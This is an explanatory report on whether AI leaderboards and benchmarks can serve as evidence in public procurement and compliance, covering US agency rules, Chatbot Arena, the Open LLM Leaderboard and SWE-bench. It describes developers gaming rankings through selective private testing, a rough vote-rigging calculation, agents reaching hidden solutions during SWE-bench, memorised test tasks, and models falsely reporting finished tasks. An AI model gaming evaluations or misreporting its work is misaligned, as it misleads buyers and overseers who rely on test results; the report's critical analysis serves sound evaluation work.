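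A footnote to M-26-04 also lets agencies use the disclosures to evaluate competing offers, as long as the tender includes relevant evaluation factors. An agency could therefore give weight to benchmark scores if it announced this beforehand. The memorandum doesn't forbid the clause about leaderboard X, but US law normally requires full and open competition. The agency would have to explain why it needs a top-ten model instead of one that does the job accurately. A safer US version would require a model card, accuracy scores and the methods behind them, and would announce that the agency will test each offered system and use the result as an evaluation factor.

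OMB acknowledges that agencies often buy models through resellers and software companies, which may know little about how the developer trained or tested them. OMB's rules will expire in December 2027 unless it extends them.

### The right to test after the sale

In September 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, issued a contract clause for language models. GSA's first draft, from February, was *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The final version took effect on 19 October as a "class deviation", which lets GSA use it before a formal rulemaking. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data.

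*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend use of the model at any time. Contractors must report a material change that makes the model less accurate or more biased, or weakens its safeguards, within seven days of identifying the change. The agency may therefore hear about it only after users have noticed.

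Zava (2026) explains in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the agency can run its own benchmarks on the product as set up for its users. Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. If another company controls the model, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and do its best to provide the successor when it becomes available, since it can hardly promise more.

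These rights are more useful to an agency than a rank because they apply to the product it has bought and continue after the contract starts. The city council could copy them by keeping a second set of questions, asking for access to any new model before the switch, and running the test again. As Zava points out, an evaluation period is of little use to a buyer with no tests to run.

### How USAi compares models

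GSA also runs USAi, a platform where federal staff can use and compare AI models. When it launched the platform in August 2025, GSA presented it as a way to explore models "prior to making procurement decisions".

A model goes through three evaluations before it appears on USAi, according to FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says* (2025). The first checks for unsafe output such as hate speech, the second measures how well the model answers questions, and the third is adversarial testing, or red-teaming. Agencies can then compare models on their everyday work and see which have the highest and lowest bias scores. The analysis uses controls from NIST and commercial testing tools. In September 2025 the platform had models from OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

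FedTech (2025) reports that agencies can also create custom tests. A US agency with the council's problem could write questions about its own services and give them to several models. Such a test would be much closer to the agency's needs than leaderboard X, though the agency should still test the finished chatbot.

In March 2026, NIST's AI centre agreed to help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks, test models in real federal work, and write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. Federal agencies may therefore come to use public benchmarks when buying AI, with government staff deciding which ones are suitable and how to read the results.

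USAi has two drawbacks that a good public leaderboard avoids. Each agency gets its own copy of the platform, and GSA can't see the usage data that other agencies collect. This protects sensitive work but makes it harder for agencies to learn from each other's comparisons. The platform also offers only models that GSA has admitted, so a small developer may be missing for reasons unrelated to quality. Agencies that use USAi should look for suppliers elsewhere too.

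GSA started charging for the USAi platform in September 2026, with a fixed fee plus usage costs. In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026), a GSA official argues that agencies save months because GSA handles buying and testing. That may be true of security checks that every agency needs, but it is less true of accuracy, since GSA can't know in advance which mistakes would matter most to each agency.

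### Have public buyers cited leaderboards?

Tenders, buying guides and agency decisions that rely on a public leaderboard are hard to find in any country. M-26-04 and USAi show official interest in benchmarks, but neither gives legal weight to a community ranking. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist, because tenders are spread over many national and local websites, and buyers seldom publish the informal research they use to choose which products to consider. An official might look at a leaderboard before writing a specification and not record it in the file.

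### What a buyer gains and risks

Officials are under pressure to buy AI quickly. When the White House (2025) announced M-25-21 and M-25-22, an official partly blamed "outdated procurement processes" for the government's slow progress with AI. A leaderboard is free to read, compares many models on the same scale, and doesn't come from the seller. For a council with no technical staff, the realistic alternative may be a sales presentation.

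As with the hiring tool, though, the leaderboard ranks the model rather than the product. If three of the council's five bidders use the same model, all three have the same rank, even if only one has connected it properly to the council's housing rules.

Rankings can also favour established companies. Volunteers tend to test models that are well known and easy to get, so a small firm's specially adapted model may never appear. But incumbents have advantages even without a leaderboard. The US health department gave all its staff Anthropic's Claude in December 2025 and, as the discounted deal neared its end, planned another award to Anthropic without competition, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026). A public test open to every developer could help a newcomer show that it deserves a trial, but a rule requiring a top-ten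 rank helps only newcomers that have already succeeded.

A rank can also change while the tender is open. Suppose the council gives ten points for first place on leaderboard X, nine for second and so on. Bidder A's model ranks third and earns eight points, and Bidder B's ranks fourth and earns seven. B gets two more points than A for its lower price, so B wins by one. Then a company that isn't bidding releases two models that score between A's and B's. B drops to sixth place and five points, and A now wins by one, although neither bidder has changed its product or its price. Points for correct answers in the council's own test would not have this problem.

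Fixing the date of the ranking would prevent the switch, but the council could then buy an obsolete model. Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November, as Zava notes. A council whose tender took longer than those 61 days could have chosen a model that was no longer available. Article 47 of the European Union's directive requires buyers to extend the deadline if they make significant changes to the tender documents. But if the leaderboard's operator replaces half the questions, the requirement changes without any change to the documents, so bidders may get no extra time.

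A losing bidder could challenge any of this. The council would have to explain why tenth place was good enough and eleventh was not, even though the gap might be within the margin of error. The bidder might also ask why the volunteers had refused or delayed its model, and the council would have no contract entitling it to their records. Under Article 41, the council must also protect competition if a bidder or a related company helped prepare the tender. This would apply if a leaderboard operator in the same corporate group as a bidder advised on the wording. The council would then have to share the relevant information with the other bidders and give them enough time to respond.

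If the council runs its own test, it can answer most of these complaints from its own records. Testing takes more work than checking a leaderboard, but several councils could share the writing of questions and keep a local section for each city. Even a shared test may be too much for a very small purchase, but a short trial with 50 real questions would still be better than relying on a leaderboard rank.

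A leaderboard is useful as screening evidence before the tender, when Article 40 lets authorities consult the market and take advice from independent experts. The council can use it to learn what is available, but should not exclude a bidder for not appearing on it. A bidder can submit a benchmark result as supporting evidence if it ran the test on the product it is offering and the questions resemble the council's task. To compare bids, the council should run the same tests on all of them under the same conditions. Unlike a top-ten place on leaderboard X, the council's own test can be conclusive for the accuracy requirement, because the tender sets the questions, the conditions and the pass mark in advance.

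## Chatbot Arena: how a public ranking was gamed and became a company

Chatbot Arena is probably the ranking suppliers are most tempted to cite. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023 as a free website where anyone could compare language models, and AI companies, journalists and academics soon treated it as the standard measure of progress. It is now a company called Arena, which sells testing to some of the developers it ranks. Its history shows how a ranking can mislead even when the votes are real and the statistics are sound.

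### What a 30-point lead means

Visitors vote between two anonymous answers and learn which models wrote them only afterwards, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the founders' paper. The site reports each model's Bradley–Terry strength on a scale like the one for chess ratings. If two models have scores *A* and *B*, the first should beat the second with probability

1/(1 + 10^((*B*−*A*)/400)).

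A 30-point lead gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.075)) ≈ 0.543, so the leader would win about 543 of 1,000 contests, an advantage few users would notice in everyday use. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time, and a 400-point lead 91%.

Arena normally lists a public model only after at least 1,000 votes, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its policy page. If a model has exactly 1,000 votes, all against evenly matched opponents and with no ties, the 95% margin of error on its share of wins is

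1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000) ≈ 0.031,

or about 22 points on Arena's scale. The margin on the gap between two such models is about 30 points, so a 30-point lead could just about be chance.

Arena has made this uncertainty easier to see. In November 2025 it began publishing a "rank spread" next to each rank, which it defines as the best and worst places a model could hold given every model's margin of error. Suppose three models score 1,500, 1,494 and 1,490, each give or take 7 points, and a fourth scores 1,470 with the same margin. The third model's range is 1,483 to 1,497, which overlaps with the ranges of both models above it but not with the fourth model's, which ends at 1,477. The third model therefore has a rank of 3 and a spread of 1 to 3. A compliance file that gives only the rank leaves out the spread, which is more informative.

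A new model has another advantage. Researchers at the University of Michigan (2025) found that Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when every model had been in the same number of comparisons. They also found that a new model could otherwise look stronger than it was. Arena says it reweights votes so that unequal sampling doesn't bias the scores. Reweighting can correct for a model having faced unusual opponents, but not for it having few votes.

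### Testing many versions and publishing one

In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few large companies had been using the site in a way most visitors didn't know about. The researchers combined several sets of records covering two million contests, 243 models and 42 providers, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 random contests from the site between January and March 2025 to look for unreleased models under code names, and identified the makers by asking the models who had built them.

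"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports 27 private versions from Meta on the main leaderboard, shortly before the company released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Including the separate leaderboard for images, Meta had 43. The paper reports none from academic labs. These counts are approximate because they rely on models identifying their makers, which models can get wrong. The three months studied also included a major Meta release.

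A provider could see how each private version scored, release the one it liked best and leave the other scores unpublished. This inflates the published result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose each version has a true score of 1,400, and each test comes out either 10 points too high or 10 points too low, with equal probability. A provider that tests one version gets 1,400 on average. If it tests two, both come out low only a quarter of the time, so the better result averages

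0.75 × 1,410 + 0.25 × 1,390 = 1,405.

With five versions, the best result averages about 1,409. Nobody has cheated in any single test, and no model has improved.

Real errors vary in size. The next table shows how far above the true score the best result would be, on average, if the errors followed a bell curve, the versions were equally good, the opponents were evenly matched, and there were no ties.

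| Versions tested | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

The effect in the table is large enough to change the order of models on a leaderboard where neighbours are a few points apart. The table doesn't show how much Meta gained, because its 27 versions were presumably not equally good.

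Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site. They submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different code names without telling the operators. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

The researchers had a stake in the outcome. Eight of the 13 worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, or at its research lab. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that one of their own models appeared in unusually few contests. Their stake gave them a motive to find fault, but the leaderboard's operators could check the experiment with two copies of Aya-Vision against their own records.

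### The operators' reply

The operators, by then called LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores for the identical model had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. They are right. If the margins are the usual 95% ones, two copies of the same model would score at least 17 points apart about one time in four. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a provider that publishes only its best result takes advantage of this noise.

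LMArena had a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing, and in their summary they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions. Elsewhere in the paper they give about 50 points from 20 versions, which can't come from the same simulation, since more versions should bring a larger gain. LMArena objected that the result depended on how much variation the researchers chose to include. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to the 14 points in the table above and seems plausible for versions of similar quality.

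LMArena also argued that the gain disappears as new votes come in after release, because those votes didn't influence which version was chosen. This is true of the part of the gain due to luck. If one version appeals more to Arena's voters, its lead will last, and LMArena considers this a benefit because the site has helped the provider find its best model. The disagreement is about what "best" means. A version can do better in these contests because it is more capable or because it is chattier, and new votes from the same kind of visitor can't be used to tell which.

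The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Singh and colleagues described private testing as an unstated policy for preferred providers. LMArena replied that its rules had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for xAI or OpenAI. Both accounts could be true, because a small lab may have been allowed to test 27 versions but not had that many, or not known that anyone did this.

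### Access to the votes

Private tests also give providers data. A provider that runs its own model for the site receives every question visitors send to that model, and each extra version brings in more questions. When Cohere went from one version to three, its share of questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Some models also appeared far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from Reka, a small company. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

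Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, whose parameters can be downloaded, together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. LMArena objected that open models accounted for 40.9%. But the researchers' two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the total and differ mainly over which models to call open.

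To test how much the data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of training data that came from the site. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also ran MMLU, the collection of exam questions.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard | Correct on MMLU |
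|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The share of wins more than doubled, a relative gain of 112%, while the exam results fell slightly. LMArena answered that Arena-Hard has no human voters, so the experiment is no evidence about scores on the live site. That is an overstatement, because the researchers report that results on Arena-Hard closely follow the live ranking (a correlation of 98.6%). Still, nobody has shown a 112% gain on the live site. The experiment is good evidence that a developer can train a model to do better on Arena-style questions without making it better at exams.

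Chatbot Arena has no fixed test, since visitors ask whatever they like, but many of their questions recur. About a fifth of the questions Cohere received between November 2024 and April 2025 were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3% of the questions from December reappeared word for word in January. A provider with many of one month's questions therefore already has some of the next month's test questions.

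### Models that stop competing

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 80% of closed models and nearly 90% of open ones.

Retiring models can distort the ranking because Bradley–Terry compares many models indirectly, through opponents they have in common. If Tom beats Susan at chess, and Susan beats Ronald at both chess and tennis, one can guess that Tom would beat Ronald at chess, but not whether he would win at tennis. The mix of questions on Chatbot Arena has changed over time, with more mathematics and programming, and the share in English fell from over 80% to nearly 50% between April 2023 and January 2025. A retired model keeps a score based on the earlier mix.

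In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed the final order of all four. The researchers invented the models and chose their strengths, so the simulation shows that the problem can occur but not how much it has affected the real ranking. For a compliance file, it is therefore worth checking that both models in a comparison were still competing when their scores were recorded.

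### The Llama 4 episode

In early April 2025, Meta's new model, Llama 4 Maverick, entered Chatbot Arena in second place. According to the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were puzzled because they found it worse than models ranked below it. Meta had apparently entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one people could use.

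A developer who downloaded Maverick because it ranked second got a different version from the one people had voted on, though the votes themselves may have been genuine. The two versions shared a name, which hid the difference, and a margin of error would not have revealed it.

A score earned by a different version of a model is invalid as compliance evidence, because legal duties apply to the product that somebody sells or uses. Suppose a company bids for the city council's chatbot contract with a score from a conversational version, then supplies the standard one. The standard version might be more or less accurate about parking permits, or more willing to follow a hostile instruction, and the council can't tell from the score. The provider of a general-purpose model has the same problem with its technical documentation, which must describe the model it places on the market.

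A version number alone may not be enough, because the same model can behave differently with a different system prompt (its standing instructions), tools or settings. A file that cites an Arena score should therefore include the provider's written confirmation that the version, system prompt, tools and settings tested match those of the product. For an open model, the provider can also record a digital fingerprint of the parameter files, which would change if anyone altered the files.

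Arena's rules now address the problem. A provider that wants a score at launch must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The policy doesn't explain how Arena would discover a difference, which could be difficult with a closed model. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the April version of the policy, also let providers choose a system prompt when a public model was tested, but the sentence allowing this was gone by late October.

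A provider also only has to keep a ranked model available for 30 days after launch. A company that builds a product on the model will need it, and evidence about it, for much longer.

### Which reforms Arena adopted

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena has clearly adopted one of them.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all private versions and allow no withdrawals | Not adopted. Providers receive the results privately and may withdraw a version during testing |
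| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Not adopted. Providers may test several, as far as Arena's system allows |
| Retire equal shares of closed, open-weight and open-source models | Not adopted. Arena reserves the right to retire models |
| Choose the contests that reduce uncertainty fastest | Not adopted in that form. Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments |
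| List every retired model | Adopted for models that no longer take part in contests |

Arena also marks some scores as preliminary. In its 2025 reply, LMArena promised to use this label when a provider had tested more than ten versions at once, and to keep it until the released model had 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers any model that Arena tested anonymously before release, but it requires only "enough" new votes. The label is the best available defence against lucky scores, and a buyer or regulator should ignore a score that still has it.

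A provider that cites an Arena score as evidence could also disclose how many versions it tried. If it refuses, a reader can't tell whether the score was the only result or the best of 27.

Anyone can inspect *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code LMArena uses to calculate its leaderboards, and run it on published votes. However, LMArena releases only a fraction of its data. Its *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* (2026) reports 50 million votes since May 2025 and 145,000 published contests, about 0.3% as many. Singh and colleagues add that the published data leaves out contests with private models. Outsiders can therefore confirm that the formula works but can't tell from the data whether a provider selected its best result.

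### How many votes would it take?

People can also vote dishonestly. Singh and colleagues didn't investigate this because they lacked the raw data, but they cite three studies that did. One found that attackers could easily work out which model had written an answer and then vote for the one they wanted to promote. The other two found that strategic voting could raise a model's rank. Singh and colleagues' own method involved asking anonymous models who made them, which suggests that voters can sometimes identify a model's maker the same way.

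A rough calculation shows what an attacker would need. Take a model that has won half of 3,000 contests against evenly matched opponents. To gain 30 points, it must raise its share of wins to 54.3%. If an attacker adds *k* false wins, then

(1,500 + *k*)/(3,000 + *k*) = 0.543,

so *k* is about 280. A gain of 10 points would take only about 90 false votes, and near the top that may be enough to overtake somebody. With 50,000 honest votes already in place, the 30-point gain would take about 4,700.

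The attack is harder because the attacker can't choose which models appear. If the target model appears in 2% of contests, the attacker needs about 14,000 contests to cast 280 useful votes. At 34%, the rate Singh and colleagues recorded for the most frequently shown models, the attacker would need about 830. Showing leading models more often therefore also makes them easier to manipulate.

The site's defences include software that looks for malicious users, Google's reCAPTCHA test for bots, a limit on votes from one internet address, and a filter for duplicate questions. These measures make a large attack more expensive, but a company with many employees or hired voters could still spread its votes over many addresses. Singh and colleagues also worry that Arena tells providers when tests begin and which code names their models have, since a provider's staff would then know what to look for.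 A tender should therefore not depend on a gap of 10 points, although none of this shows that a provider has rigged the current ranking.

### Customers who are also contestants

The researchers who started Chatbot Arena had no commercial interest to protect. In spring 2025 they announced that it would become a company, LMArena. The company said at the time that it had not fully worked out how it would make money, but it soon did.

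| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Berkeley researchers start Chatbot Arena |
| May 2025 | LMArena announces a $100 million seed round |
| September 2025 | It launches a paid service, AI Evaluations |
| January 2026 | It raises $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion and changes its name to Arena |
| June 2026 | Its annualised revenue reaches $100 million, up from $30 million at the time of the January round |
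| October 2026 | It raises $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion |

The October figures come from *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The university still has a financial interest because its investment arm co-led the first two rounds, according to LMArena and The Information. Three founders now lead the company, with Anastasios Angelopoulos as chief executive, Wei-Lin Chiang as chief technology officer and Ion Stoica as chairman, according to *Arena*, a page by the investor Lightspeed. Most voters are still unpaid visitors, but volunteers no longer maintain the leaderboard.

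The Information reported in January that Arena's customers included OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft. All four develop AI models, so Arena earns money from companies whose products it ranks. When it launched the paid service, LMArena promised to evaluate all models by the same method, whatever its commercial interests, and to keep the public leaderboard free. There is no evidence that a customer has bought a better score. Arena has a good reason not to sell one, since its customers would soon have no use for a ranking that people believed was for sale.

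The conflict of interest is more likely to affect the rules than individual scores. According to Sacra, an investment research firm, customers pay for the number of contests, votes and questions they use, so Arena earns more when developers test more. The limit of three private versions at a time that Singh and colleagues proposed could therefore cost Arena money. In *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, Constantin (2026) reports that the chief executive acknowledges the income isn't recurring. Arena has to win it again with each round of testing, which gives large customers some influence even if they never ask for anything.

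Paid evaluations have some advantages as evidence. The old project had no contracts, while AI Evaluations comes with agreed delivery times and representative samples of the feedback. A detailed report on one model version, with samples, would be far more useful to the AI Office than a place on the public list. A provider that hired Arena for outside testing under the EU Code of Practice would still have to show that Arena was independent of it, which might be difficult for a large customer.

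IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Arena presents itself as the neutral outsider the industry needs to check whether AI is safe in practice. In October, Arena released a preliminary alignment ranking, which measures whether models do things the user didn't ask for, attribute facts to the wrong source, or falsely report that they have finished a task. Several OpenAI models ranked near the top. Their positions may well reflect how they behave, but OpenAI pays Arena, so a regulator would want to see the test and the contracts before relying on the ranking.

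### Does any rule ask what users prefer?

Even with honest votes, a fixed model version and no conflict of interest, Arena's main ranking measures which answers its visitors like, not whether they are correct, a distinction The Next Web (2026) also makes. Suppose a visitor asks Arena something a tenant might ask the council's chatbot, such as how much notice a landlord must give. One model replies warmly and at length with the wrong period, and another gives the right period in one dry sentence. The visitor probably doesn't know the answer and may vote for the first. Arena's *FAQ* says that the rating method can take account of style, which should reduce the reward for a pleasant manner but can't make up for what the voter doesn't know.

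The voters are also not a sample of any particular product's users. Singh and colleagues note that the site attracts many software developers and limits questions to 12,000 characters, which excludes long documents. In one published set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. This is not a problem for finding a good general chatbot, but a hospital or a benefits office has different users with different questions.

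The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems include accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and a popular model can fail all three. Its rules on systemic risk concern capabilities and dangers. High scores from voters may reflect high capability, but they can also reflect flattery, and the Code of Practice treats harmful manipulation as a risk in its own right. Voter scores are most relevant to the US government's memorandum M-26-04, which lets agencies ask suppliers for benchmark scores on helpfulness. Preference votes are reasonable evidence of helpfulness, though an agency would learn more from the votes of its own staff.

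A public buyer could also make user satisfaction a requirement. The council could ask 200 residents to compare the bidders' chatbots without knowing which was which, then rank them with the same Bradley–Terry formula. This would apply Chatbot Arena's best feature, blind comparison, to the products on offer and the people who would use them. The council should still test accuracy separately.

An Arena rank is good screening evidence for choosing which models to try. The score can be supporting evidence for a claim about general helpfulness or user preference if it is no longer preliminary, the ranked version matches the product, and the provider discloses how many versions it tested. If two models' rank spreads don't overlap, it can also be comparative evidence that Arena's visitors preferred one to the other, but not that the preferred model is safer or more accurate. It is not conclusive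 evidence for any of the legal requirements discussed here, because popularity with Arena's visitors is not the test of compliance for any of them.

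## Upkeep and money: the Open LLM Leaderboard, SWE-bench and AILuminate

Arena covers its costs by selling tests to companies whose models it ranks. Three other well-known projects have relied on other kinds of support. Hugging Face, a model-sharing company, ran the Open LLM Leaderboard on otherwise idle processors. Academics started SWE-bench, a programming test, but OpenAI has since done much of the checking. AILuminate, a safety benchmark, belongs to MLCommons, an industry association.

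These arrangements matter because Article 18 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep their technical documentation for ten years after a product goes on the market. Asking whether a citation would still be valid after five years is therefore a fairly lenient standard. An authority reviewing this documentation would want to find the cited result, check that it was correct at the time, and perhaps repeat the test.

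A benchmark test may be impossible to repeat, however good the leaderboard's records are. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of software built on commercial models, cites reports that such models now last 6–12 months, down from 18–24. After a model's shutdown date, every request to it fails, and customers can't keep a copy. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of AI models in papers. In 41.6% of them, the model had a confirmed retirement date within two years of the paper's publication, and in 256 cases it had already been retired when the paper appeared. A provider that relies on a benchmark result should therefore keep the complete test logs.

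### The Open LLM Leaderboard: spare processors and a sudden end

Hugging Face researchers set up the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023 after mostly failing to reproduce the scores that developers published for their own models. They explain in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* that they gave every model the same questions in the same order, using the same software. About two million people visited the leaderboard in ten months. Hugging Face puts the number of models evaluated at over 11,000.

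A bill for all this is hard to find, but the company's carbon figures allow a rough estimate. Hugging Face's *CO₂ Emissions and Models Performance* (2025) reports that some community models with fewer than 10 billion parameters achieved good scores for less than 5 kg of CO₂. According to Hugging Face's *C02 calculation*, the tests ran on eight H100 chips that together draw 5.6 kilowatts, and each kilowatt-hour produces 269.8 g of CO₂. An hour of testing therefore accounts for

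5.6 × 269.8 ≈ 1,511 g,

and 5 kg for about 3.3 hours, or 26 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, that is $66 for one small model. If all 4,576 models on the leaderboard's second version had cost the same, the total would be about $300,000, without any salaries. Larger models cost more.

Hugging Face paid less than that because it used spare capacity. As a result, models had to wait in a queue, and in 2024 the company let users vote on which ones to evaluate first. A provider couldn't count on getting a score before its release date.

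In June 2024, Hugging Face replaced the benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Models had reached the human baseline on three of the old ones, and some developers' training data contained two others. The old version also had errors, such as software that treated a colon as the end of an answer and so penalised wordy models.

The company changed the arithmetic too. Guessing between two options gets half the answers right, so raw percentages flatter weak models on multiple-choice tests. The new scores set guessing at 0 and a perfect result at 100. Hugging Face gives an example with two models and two tests:

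| | Test with free answers | Test with two options per question | Old average | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0% | 52% | 26 | 2 |
| Model B | 10% | 40% | 25 | 5 |

Model A's 52% becomes (52 − 50)/50 = 4%, and Model B's 40% becomes 0 because it is worse than guessing. The same answers put A ahead under the old method and B ahead under the new one. On the real leaderboard, Hugging Face said five leading models kept fairly stable ranks after the change. Some others that had done well on the old maths test scored almost nothing on the new one. A file that cites "third place on the Open LLM Leaderboard" without a version number is therefore ambiguous.

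The new version also had a fault in its maths test, which contained 1,324 problems. Models had to put each answer in one exact sentence so that software could extract it, and the software often marked a correct answer wrong if the model worded the sentence differently or drew a box around the number. It also failed to recognise 0.333333 as a third. When a user, SandInTheDunes, asked about one model's suspiciously low maths result in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, the maintainers replied that such models didn't follow the required format.

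Hugging Face fixed the fault in February 2025. Its *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the company changed the marking software and re-evaluated all 3,751 models submitted by then. Models gained an average of 61 correct answers, or 4.66 percentage points. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek models almost tripled. The top four places overall stayed the same, but some models rose by 200 places or more.

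This was thorough work for a project with no duty to correct its errors. Still, the leaderboard had shown wrong scores for up to eight months, and Hugging Face had no way to reach everyone who had copied a wrong score into a file.

The leaderboard closed to submissions four weeks later, on 13 March 2025, and its creators considered it obsolete, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026). Models were improving at reasoning and at working as agents, which the six benchmarks didn't test. Choosing new benchmarks and running thousands of models again would have been expensive, though money was not the stated reason. In a post about the closure, the user burtenshaw welcomed a future in which many community leaderboards share the work. One person complained in reply that independent developers had lost the place where they could compare their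 models with everybody else's.

The leaderboard's results remained available after updates stopped. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* holds 7,059 datasets from the first version, and Kearns downloaded detailed results from the second. Of the second version's 4,576 models, 181 had incomplete results, and Kearns could not find out why. Researchers also kept using the leaderboard. For example, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) included it in an analysis of popular benchmarks after the updates had ended.

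A careful citation to this leaderboard has a fair chance of lasting five years. All the models were open, so anyone who kept a copy of the model and the test software can repeat the test. The file must name the software version, because Hugging Face found that newer releases gave different results. The archive is the weak point, because it will stay online only as long as Hugging Face chooses to host it.

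In February 2026, Hugging Face introduced a successor, *Community Evals* (2026), that it doesn't have to run centrally. Each benchmark collects scores from the models' own pages, and any user can submit a score with a link to its source. The site records when each score appeared and what changed later, which is an improvement for anyone who needs evidence. But developers can hide results on their own pages. Kearns notes that results on the old leaderboard became public and permanent once a developer had submitted a model.

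### SWE-bench: who checks the answer key?

SWE-bench dates from 2023 and uses real faults from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the scoring. The model gets a description of the fault and the project's code from before the repair, and has to fix the code. The result is then checked with two sets of tests that the model can't see. The first set failed before the repair and should pass once the fault is fixed. The second checks that the model's changes haven't broken anything that worked before. The model gets credit only if its code passes every test.

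The projects' programmers had written these tests to check their own fixes, so a different but correct fix could fail. Some task descriptions also left out necessary details. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 good ones, which it published in August as SWE-bench Verified.

AI companies soon quoted the score whenever they released a model. Reiter (2025) named SWE-bench and Chatbot Arena as the most respectable leaderboards, but warned that companies had strong incentives to game them because a high position brought in money, especially from investors. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that NIST's AI centre later found that agents could sometimes reach the solutions during the test.

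In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were to blame. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138.

| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
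|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on details that the description doesn't require | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check for functions that the description doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% |

In one task, for example, a repair fails unless it includes a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the difficult tasks that OpenAI selected. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500, though there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit. If no model could legitimately pass any of the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the leading models were already close to that.

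Some models passed tasks that should have been almost impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the leaders' entire gain over the previous six months. In one case, its written reasoning included the software version that introduced a setting the hidden tests required. This information apparently came from the project's release notes.

This is contamination, and SWE-bench is badly exposed to it because the faults, the repairs and the discussions about them are all public, and developers train their models on public code. To find out how far this went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, over 15 rounds each. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Gemini did this for one task when given only the task's identification code.

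The experiment shows that models remember some tasks, but not how many points this adds. Suppose a model can solve 70% of unfamiliar tasks and 95% of those it saw in training. If it has seen a fifth of the benchmark, it will score

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 95% = 75%.

Memory accounts for five points, and a reader who sees only the 75% can't separate them from ability.

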